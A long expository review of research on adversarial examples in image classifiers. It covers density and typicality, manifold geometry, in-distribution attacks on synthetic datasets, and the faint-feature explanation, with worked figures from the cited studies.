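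Accuracy on test images predicts accuracy on future images only if the same process produces both, so the change of process explains why a good test score doesn't protect against adversarial examples. It can't explain why the classifier fails, because adding random noise to every picture also changes the process, and networks mostly cope with that. If unfamiliarity causes adversarial examples, the reason must be that the perturbed images lie in regions of low density or far from the manifold.

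### Why density is hard to read

In high dimensions, the images with the highest density are not the most familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over images, whose density is highest at a plain grey picture and falls in every direction. At CIFAR-10 size (3,072 values per image), nearly every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations from the grey picture, where the density is lower by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. There is so much more space at that distance than near the centre that practically no sample looks plain grey. The samples fall in what Nalisnick and colleagues call the typical set, the images whose log-density is close to the distribution's average.

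Models of real images have a similar property. One model of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though nobody saw the model generate one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that several kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Typicality may not be the whole reason, since a test the group later based on typicality gave very different results for different models on the same pair of datasets. But a high density doesn't guarantee that an image is familiar.

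Low density also needs careful interpretation, because the effect of a change on density depends heavily on its direction. In a Gaussian, moving k standard deviations from the mean along one direction multiplies the density by e^(−k²/2). A change of length 0.03 therefore lowers the density by half a percent along a direction in which images have a standard deviation of 0.3, but by a factor of about 10²² along one with a standard deviation of 0.003. An attacked image can thus look the same as the original and still have a vastly lower density.

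### What PixelDefend measured

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether adversarial examples have low density. It proposed that classifiers fail on them because of covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution but the correct label for each input stays the same.

They estimated density with a PixelCNN trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. This model predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row, and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole image. They then ran four kinds of attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, on a separate ResNet classifier with 92% accuracy. Attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones under every attack.

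To turn this into a test for a single image, Song and colleagues counted how many of the N training images were no more likely than the new one. If that number is T, the p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

An image less likely than all 50,000 training images gets p = 1/50,001. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if they come from the same distribution as the training images. The p-values of attacked images clustered near zero. This clustering was weaker but still clear for two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the network.

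The likelihoods are good evidence that perturbation lowers density, because each attacked image differs from a clean one only by the perturbation. But Song and colleagues also perturbed images randomly, adding a whole number from −8 to 8 to each pixel value. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where more bits mean a less likely image. Clean test images averaged 3.0 bits, and only 175 of 10,000 needed more than 4.5, compared with 9,874 of the randomly perturbed images. The ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the randomly perturbed images correctly, compared with 15% after the fast gradient sign method and none after an iterative attack.

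We should expect the noisy images to have low likelihood. A random change with 17 equally likely outcomes takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits to record, so no model could encode noisy images in fewer than about 4.1 bits per value on average (apart from a small effect at pure black and white, where values can move in only one direction). Much of what the PixelCNN detects may be fine grain that no model could predict from the neighbouring pixels.

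Song and colleagues responded to the noise result by arguing that nothing in the training data forces a classifier to tolerate noise. As an example, they described a classifier that copies the ResNet's label if the image needs fewer than 4.5 bits per value and otherwise picks a label at random. By their calculation, it would label about 90.6% of clean test images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. So low density can explain why training did not rule out errors on attacked images, but not why the ResNet gets attacked images wrong and noisy ones right, since both have low density. That difference must come from how the network responds to particular directions of change in the image.

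The rank test also flags only images that are too improbable. PixelCNNs were among the models that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the test would probably accept many house numbers as ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A newer measure uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and can estimate how steeply the log-density changes at any point. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that this slope is larger for more strongly perturbed images, and takes this to mean that they lie far from high-density regions. Detectors built on such differences have proved unreliable, because attackers who know about a detector can often find perturbations that fool both it and the classifier.

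### Directions off the manifold

Almost every photograph lies slightly off any low-dimensional manifold, because sensor noise and rounding shift its pixel values. The manifold sense of "out of distribution" therefore has to depend on distance. *GeoDetect* (2026) assumes that clean points lie within a distance α of the manifold and derives that attacked points lie at least γ away, with γ larger than α. It reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, moved the model's internal representations in directions that are rare for clean images. But this displacement is inside the network, so it doesn't show that the pixels moved farther from the manifold than random noise would have moved them.

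Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural images, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, built datasets whose manifolds they knew. They focus on codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. In their setting, the attacker may perturb any point on the manifold, not only a test image, by up to ε. A robust classifier must therefore give the right label throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, which has as many dimensions as the whole space.

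Training points cover very little of that tube when the codimension is high. One of their datasets consists of two parallel flat squares, each 20 units on a side, with a gap of 2 between them. They placed 450 training points so that every point on the squares is within a distance of 1 from a training point. For this dataset, their upper bound on the share of the radius-1 tube that lies equally close to a training point works out at

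(2π/d) × (450/800),

where d is the dimension of the space and 800 is the combined area of the squares. In 3 dimensions the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. In 502 dimensions it is 0.7%. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially on this dataset with ε = 1, attacks with smaller perturbations still succeeded, and the perturbations needed became smaller as the codimension rose.

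But a high codimension does not make every classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors under attack on the same data at any codimension tested. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that such a classifier is robust whenever the training points are dense enough. Directions off the manifold give an attacker more options, but whether any of them works depends on the classifier. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) argue in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* that training constrains a network only along the manifold, so its behaviour elsewhere is essentially random, which may explain why some of these directions would work against a trained network.

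Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested which way attacks point, using two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 placed in spaces of increasing dimension. They trained networks to tell the circles apart, applied the fast gradient method, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share expected for random directions, which follows from geometry alone.

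| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that adversarial perturbations line up well with the perpendicular directions. This is less impressive at high codimension, where almost every direction is nearly perpendicular. At codimension 500, attacks were perpendicular slightly less often than random directions would be. At codimension 1, they were perpendicular clearly more often than random directions would be, but the only perpendicular direction there runs straight towards or away from the other circle. An attack along it moves the input towards the other class, as one would expect even against an ideal classifier.

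The same problem would affect photographs. If natural CIFAR-10 images lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, a random perturbation is typically within about 5° of perpendicular to that manifold. Finding that attacks on photographs are nearly perpendicular would therefore not distinguish them from random noise. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that earlier work of this kind relied on synthetic data and small datasets.

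### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues start from the network instead of the data. For each class, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They propose that this set spreads through so much of image space that every photograph lies close to it. On this account, an attacker can make the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat because the photograph is already close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

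To sample the set, they fill an image with random pixel values and follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat". Along the way, they reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They stop when the confidence passes 90%, then start again from fresh noise, up to a million times for each class.

They estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

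(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072. The two-nearest-neighbour method instead divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. The median result is 2^(1/d) for a set of dimension d, which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. The method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, so it gives only a lower bound for large dimensions.

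| CIFAR-10, per class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network had 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet network gave a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, the images matching a string of random letters had about the same dimension as those matching "a photo of a bedroom". The samples in all these cases look like noise to people.

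#### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the network's set with an ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point in a space of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension in which the ellipsoid is completely flat adds 1/6. In the other d dimensions the image lies about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and only the part of that distance beyond R counts.

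Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509, close to the 512 expected between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the squared distance falls sharply, to about 11 by the formula and about 50 in their simulation.

The squared distance does not fall far enough to explain attacks, because a perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel value has a squared length of only about 3. The size of the ellipsoid matters as much as its dimension. If R were 10 instead of 19.3, a full-dimensional ellipsoid would be at a squared distance of about 160. The toy model supports the intuition that larger sets are closer to everything, but it doesn't show that dimension alone puts a wrong label within the usual limit.

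#### Does dimension explain robustness?

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower in dimension and farther from the starting noise, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. In a few classes of the most robust networks, where the participation ratio was lowest, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% had ratios of 140, 133 and 80 for those classes.

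The correlation is striking, but its meaning depends on what the dimension estimates measure. Strictly speaking, every network's set has all 3,072 dimensions, because scores vary continuously and an image with 95% confidence can change slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. The set of images that people would call cats is also full-dimensional, because people still see a cat after faint noise is added to every pixel. The natural photographs in the comparison are only a small part of that set. The participation ratio measures how evenly a particular sample is spread, so it depends heavily on how the images were sampled.

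The sampling starts from noise, which already has the highest possible participation ratio. For pure noise, the ratio estimated from a million images would be about 3,063. Tiny changes to noise are enough to make an ordinary network confident, so its samples are mostly the starting noise, and one would expect a ratio of about 3,060. The result does show that an image the network confidently classifies as a "cat" lies very near almost any noise image. But it doesn't independently show that the set has a high dimension and that this causes the short distances.

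For the same reason, the correlations may be partly built into the method. If a network resists small changes, the search has to move farther from the starting noise, and the samples lose more of the noise's even spread. Robust networks would then tend to get lower dimension estimates even if dimension played no part in making them robust. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images and found distances that were slightly shorter but strongly correlated with those from noise. This makes the distances more relevant to real attacks, but the dimension estimates still come from searches that started from noise.

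The two-nearest-neighbour method gives only lower bounds, but this matters less for the main comparison because a bound of 500 is already far above 20, and the order of the networks stayed the same as the sample grew. However, only the participation ratio supports the claim that a network's set nearly fills image space.

The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, which could lower their estimated dimension. They are typically only 60 to 70% confident in their correct labels on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. As with a linear classifier, scaling up all of a robust network's scores would raise its confidence without changing its robust accuracy. The search would then stop sooner, and the estimated dimension would probably rise. Dimension at a fixed confidence level therefore can't determine robustness, though it may still be a useful sign of it.

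One of the 18 networks also fits poorly with the strongest version of the hypothesis, because it was considerably robust even though its estimated dimension was very high. Its robust accuracy was 43%, but its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise.

A common cause could explain much of the correlation. If adversarial training makes a network's scores change more slowly with the pixels, an attacker has to move both noise and photographs farther to get a wrong label. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to reduce the dimension of its set. Training a network to reduce that dimension without using adversarial examples, and then attacking it, would test the hypothesis more directly, much as researchers penalised curvature to test whether low curvature contributes to robustness.

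## Adversarial errors within the data distribution

If unfamiliar inputs were the whole cause of adversarial examples, a classifier that had learned its task well would make no such errors on inputs that could have come from the process that generated its training data. Nobody has an exact description of that process for photographs, so several groups have generated datasets with known procedures and restricted their attacks to inputs that the same procedure can produce. Any misclassified input they find therefore lies within the training distribution, although they found it by searching rather than by sampling at random.

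### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a simple synthetic dataset of points in n-dimensional space. Points in one class lie at distance 1 from the origin and points in the other at distance 1.3, with every direction equally likely. All points on a sphere have the same density, so a misclassified point there can't be improbable compared with the others or lie off the manifold. A perfect classifier only has to measure the distance from the origin.

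With n = 500, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. They then ran a modified projected gradient descent that rescaled the point to its original length after each step, which kept it on its sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

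Being far from any training point is not enough to explain these errors as responses to unfamiliar inputs, because the test points are also far from the training points and the network labelled all of them correctly. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a random location on that sphere is typically about 1.2 away.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose errors they could work out exactly. It assigns a point to the inner sphere when

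α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's depend on the learned parameters. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates sum to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of the α's. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than half of the α's were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

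A random point's length is spread almost evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the α's that are too small offset those that are too large. An attacker shifts some of the length into coordinates whose α's exceed 1, until the weighted average of all the α's exceeds 1 too. As in the linearity argument, many small effects that cancel under random changes add up under deliberate ones, but here no input is unfamiliar. The same design trained on 50 million points got every α right, so the errors weren't inevitable.

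### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier can't keep its errors far from typical points on the inner sphere unless it makes extremely few of them. If it mislabels a share μ of the sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away is a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, whichever pole one picks, so a cap with any noticeable share of the area reaches almost down to the equator.

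For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the bound on how far away the errors can be is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, only roughly doubles the bound, to about 0.21.

The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to its nearest errors was close to the bound. They concluded that adversarial examples on this dataset follow logically from test error, however small.

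Their main network fits this conclusion less well. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover roughly one point in 35,000, so 10 million random points would have hit it nearly 300 times, but they hit no errors. The network's errors were therefore closer than its error rate required, so something about how it learned must also have mattered.

The bound also depends on the sphere being the same in all directions, whereas handwritten digits, like other image data, vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST by cutting off the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction of greatest variation. Digits were on average 6.59 from this set in Euclidean distance, whereas an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and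 colleagues had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest known errors were 5.0 away, though an attack may have missed closer ones. So on MNIST, a small test error doesn't by itself force errors to be nearby.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a similar relationship in real images, using errors on noisy copies of a picture instead of errors on the test set. For a linear classifier the relationship is exact. Suppose a picture lies at distance d from the decision boundary, and somebody adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. If the noise carries the picture across with probability μ, then

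d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

In an example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, which puts the decision boundary 0.23 from the original image. At CIFAR-10 size, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. A classifier that correctly classifies 99% of images with random changes of that size can therefore still fail under a deliberate change less than a twentieth as large.

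To test whether neural networks behave this way, the researchers found the noise level that gave each test picture a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures fell close to the linear prediction, though individual pictures can depart from it widely. For one ImageNet photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. The search found an image with that label at 0.189, but when any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024.

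No theorem guarantees the relationship for clean pictures. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from a picture and wrong everywhere beyond. It would then mislabel nearly every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, even though the nearest error to the clean picture is 5 away. But for any classifier with an error rate of μ on the noisy copies, at least half of those copies are guaranteed to lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

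MNIST is again an exception. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes much better than an ordinary one, but it was less accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, at 78.2% compared with 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a departure from linearity, since the network appears to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white.

These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, because the examples are roughly where a nearly flat boundary would put them. But the results are weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because noisy photographs also have low density. The study therefore connects errors on one kind of unusual input with errors on another.

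### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared ordinary attacks with attacks that can only produce images on the manifold. They made one of their datasets, FONTS, with a program that randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so they knew its manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a generative model for each class. Each model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image.

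They first ran ordinary attacks on the pixels and looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each result. On FONTS, this point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They explain that a well-trained network's loss is near zero all along the manifold, so the loss can rise quickly only in directions that lead away from the manifold.

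The explanation is plausible, but the angle is weak evidence for it because random perturbations would also be nearly perpendicular, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment.

For the on-manifold attack, Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code instead of the pixels, within a limit, and then used the program or generative model to produce the image. This attack also fooled the networks, although such errors were much harder to find. It made meaningful changes, such as rotating a letter or removing the tail of an 8.

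The FONTS result is more reliable than those on the other datasets, where some of the generated images, especially the faces, weren't realistic. Some of the supposed on-manifold errors on those datasets may therefore have been off the true manifold. The correct label can also change, even though each class has its own model to prevent this, because a generated 7 can look exactly like a 1.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both problems with a dataset of line drawings called Squiggles. The task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a latent code and can also compute the correct label, so the researchers could check after every attack whether the correct label had changed. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings of 60 × 60 pixels without repeating any, and it labelled 98.75% of test drawings correctly.

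They attacked the latent codes at nine different strengths, and the most effective attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. An attack on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86%, even though a Euclidean limit of 0.15 made the change very hard to see.

The errors also occurred on different kinds of drawings. Kindermans and Staats measured how far a curve's latent code had to move before the correct label changed. The smallest distance they tried was enough to change the label for 53% of the ordinary test errors, compared with 6% of all drawings. The on-manifold attack also tended to succeed on curves near the true boundary, many of which look ambiguous to people, whereas the pixel attack worked on almost any drawing, including ones with a large, obvious loop.

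This is the best available evidence that imperceptible attacks usually depend on leaving the manifold. Adding random noise to the training drawings, which in effect thickens the manifold, raised accuracy under the same pixel attack to 92.84%. The finding limits what one can infer from the spheres experiment, though it doesn't contradict it. Errors on the spheres lay near typical points of the distribution, while errors on the drawings were mostly confined to hard cases. Kindermans and Staats point out that people can't tell by looking whether a change to a point in 500 dimensions is perceptible. Line drawings are closer to photographs in this respect, though much simpler, and no photographic dataset has 66 million images with perfectly reliable labels.

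### Moving the camera

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched for errors in pictures of three-dimensional objects. They took computer models of objects in 11 categories, gave them all the same matte surface and background, and rendered about half a million training images. Ten numbers describe the camera, and eleven describe each of up to four lights. Because they drew these numbers from fixed ranges, they could limit a search to scenes that might have appeared in training.

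Their search starts from a correctly labelled picture and makes small random changes to the camera or the lights. It keeps the versions for which the network is least confident of the right answer, makes further changes in the directions that lowered that confidence, and stops at the network's first error or after 15 rounds. It uses no gradients, because gradient methods had worked poorly with so few numbers to adjust.

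| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Errors found by moving the camera | Average change in camera parameters | Errors found by changing the lights | Average change in light parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
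| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

(The changes are percentages of the range each parameter could take. Each success rate is an average over ten batches of 20 pictures.)

So a network can label a picture correctly and then fail when the camera moves very slightly to an equally likely position. This shows that in-distribution errors occur close to correct inputs for recognisable objects as well as for abstract spheres. Madan and colleagues found similar errors near ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates new viewpoints, but they acknowledge that those images are only approximately in-distribution.

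However, the networks were much less accurate than the one trained on spheres. ResNet18 mislabelled a quarter of new images even without an attack, and its mistakes were scattered over the whole range of camera positions, so a search that renders many nearby views is likely to find one. The more accurate of the seven networks tested were generally harder to fool by moving the camera. The errors found this way may simply be ordinary test errors that happen to lie near correctly labelled pictures.

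Madan and colleagues see their results as support for the theory that high-dimensional data mostly lie near the true boundaries between classes, so a model that misplaces a boundary slightly will make errors close to most inputs. Their simpler experiments support this theory better, because the classes were two separate cubes and the errors they plotted lay next to the edge of a class. The theory is hard to apply to the rendered scenes. A chair is still a chair wherever the camera moves, so the search never reaches or approaches a true boundary in camera position, though some views of a chair may resemble views of another object.

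### Whether these are the same errors

Even a 2% camera movement shifts every edge in the picture, and pixels along those edges can change by far more than 8/255. The search also had no fixed perturbation limit. Most of the errors that Madan and colleagues found, like errors on rotated letters, are therefore probably not adversarial examples in the usual sense. These errors could have a different cause from errors under imperceptible pixel changes.

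Two results suggest that on-manifold attacks and ordinary pixel attacks exploit at least partly different weaknesses. If the weakness were the same, we would expect both attacks to become easier or harder together. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but on FONTS the pixel attack worked about as well as before unless the networks were trained adversarially. Kindermans and Staats redrew their curves at 120 × 120 pixels, which left the latent codes unchanged but added many more directions off the manifold. Accuracy under the strongest on-manifold attack rose to 98.62%, while the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

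The spheres show that a very accurate network can make errors on familiar inputs close to ones it labels correctly. But in image datasets whose manifold researchers know, most imperceptible attacks seem to succeed by leaving the manifold. Like low density, leaving the manifold doesn't explain why random steps off it do so much less harm.

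## What it means to weight a feature heavily

The weight on a feature is how much a classifier's score changes per unit of change in that feature. In a linear classifier it is a fixed coefficient. In a deep network it is a slope, which can differ from one image to the next. (This is not quite the usual meaning. A neuron's weights, as Petersen and Zech (2025) define them in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, are the numbers that multiply its inputs before it adds them up, and the slope at a given image depends on many of these numbers together.)

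A feature's weight differs from its contribution, the share of the score it usually accounts for on natural images. A feature that hardly varies can have a large weight and still contribute little. Weight also depends on units. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, dividing every weight by 255 leaves the classifier's behavior unchanged. The distinction between weight and contribution matters for adversarial examples because the perturbation limit fixes the units and lets an attacker change every pixel by the same amount, however little that pixel varies in natural images.

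### Why a faint feature gets a large coefficient

Suppose a feature has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ in both. If the classes are equally common, a feature value of x changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities) by

2μx / σ².

The best weight for the feature is therefore 2μ/σ². For example, a classifier might use two independent features, one visible and one faint, where μ and σ for the faint feature are each a twentieth of their values for the visible one.

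| | Visible feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±1 | ±0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses it alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Weight | 2 | 40 |
| Contribution to the log-odds at the class mean | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on the log-odds of changing it by 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |

Both features are equally informative and contribute equally on natural data. The faint one needs twenty times the weight because its values are one-twentieth the size. These weights are ideal if the only goal is accuracy on natural data, so they are not a training error.

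A classifier that uses both features is 92.1% accurate. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.1, accuracy falls to 47.2%, and changes to the faint feature cause nearly all of the drop. A classifier that ignored the faint feature would be only 84.1% accurate without an attack, but still 81.6% accurate under the same attack.

### Faint inputs that predict the label

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to thousands of faint features. In its model, one visible input equals the label (+1 or −1) most of the time, say 95%, and equals its opposite otherwise. There are also many faint inputs, for example 10,000, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero, such as 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1.

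Guessing the class from the sign of a single faint input is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and largely ignore the visible input.

Here the average of the faint inputs gets a heavy weight, but no single input does. By the formula above, the ideal weight on each faint input is 0.06, about a fiftieth of the 2.94 on the visible input. The ideal weight on the faint inputs' average is 600.

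If an attacker shifts every faint input by 0.06 away from the true label, the average changes from +0.03 to −0.03. This shift is 6% of a standard deviation for each input but six standard deviations for the average, so a classifier that uses only the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. If the attacker instead moved each input up or down by 0.06 at random, the average would typically change by 0.0006, which is too little to noticeably affect the classifier's accuracy.

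The attacked point is also an ordinary draw from the data. Subtracting 0.06 from inputs with mean +0.03 gives inputs with mean −0.03 and the same standard deviation, which is exactly how the faint inputs of the −1 class are distributed. The visible input keeps its old value, usually +1, but one in twenty draws from the −1 class has that value too. The attacked point's density is typically about 19 times lower than the original's, which is a small difference in 10,001 dimensions. The point isn't off any manifold, because the data fill the whole space. It differs from an ordinary draw only in that an attacker chose it.

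The classifier may not have made a mistake. Anyone who found the attacked point in the natural data and knew the model's probabilities would conclude that its label was very probably −1. The classifier's answer counts as an error only because people, who go by the visible input, would still give the point its original label.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this problem. If the visible input is right with probability p, and a classifier's error rate on natural data is at most δ, then its accuracy under the attack is at most

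δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on natural data is at most 19% accurate under attack. In natural data, the visible and faint inputs conflict mostly in the 5% of cases where the visible input is wrong, so an accurate classifier has to follow the faint inputs when they conflict. After the attack, they also conflict in the 95% of cases where the visible input is right, and the classifier still follows the faint inputs, which are now wrong. The theorem applies to any classifier, linear or not, and more training data wouldn't help.

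A second theorem shows that when the faint inputs are slightly stronger (means of at least 0.04 in this example), a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% accuracy on natural data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training reduces the weights on the faint inputs to zero, so accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this on real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. On the training images, at ε = 0.2, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. The reported test figures for the adversarially trained model can't be right, because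 they show higher accuracy under attack than without one. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

The model predicts this, but only for a linear classifier on an easy task. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that with limited data, some pixels will correlate with the label by chance. A classifier will put weight on these too, and an attack on them would exploit patterns that predict nothing in new images. The theorem also assumes that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, but people seem to be both for most photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a trained network may rely on faint patterns even where an accurate and robust classifier exists.

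### Inputs that never vary

A model can also have large weights that don't correspond to any pattern in the data. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti illustrate their argument about unconstrained directions with logistic regression on data that vary in only a few of many directions. Training determines the weights along those few directions and leaves the rest unconstrained.

A simple example is a classifier with one informative input, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label, and 10,000 other inputs that are zero in every image. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on the zero inputs keep their random starting values, which have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the informative input ends up with a weight of 1, the score equals that input, so the classifier is always right.

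Suppose an attacker moves each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. These weights have an average size of about 0.008, so the score falls by 0.02 × 0.008 × 10,000 ≈ 1.6. A score of +1 becomes about −0.6, and the label flips. Moving each input up or down by 0.02 at random would typically change the score by only 0.02.

This attacked point lies outside the data. Every natural image has zeros in those 10,000 places, so the point has zero density. The perturbation is also unrelated to the other class, since it only follows the signs of random numbers that training never changed.

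The arithmetic in the two cases is the same ε × m × n sum, but the diagnosis is the opposite.

| | Faint inputs that predict the label | Inputs that are always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.03 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights on the 10,000 inputs | 1 | about 80 |
| Change to each input | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Score after the attack | −0.03 | about −0.6 |
| Accuracy if the classifier ignores those inputs | 95% | 100% |
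| Where the attacked point lies | among ordinary data | where data never occur |
| Effect of the same perturbation on a separately trained classifier | flips the label | almost none |

(The scores for the faint inputs are those of a classifier that averages them.)

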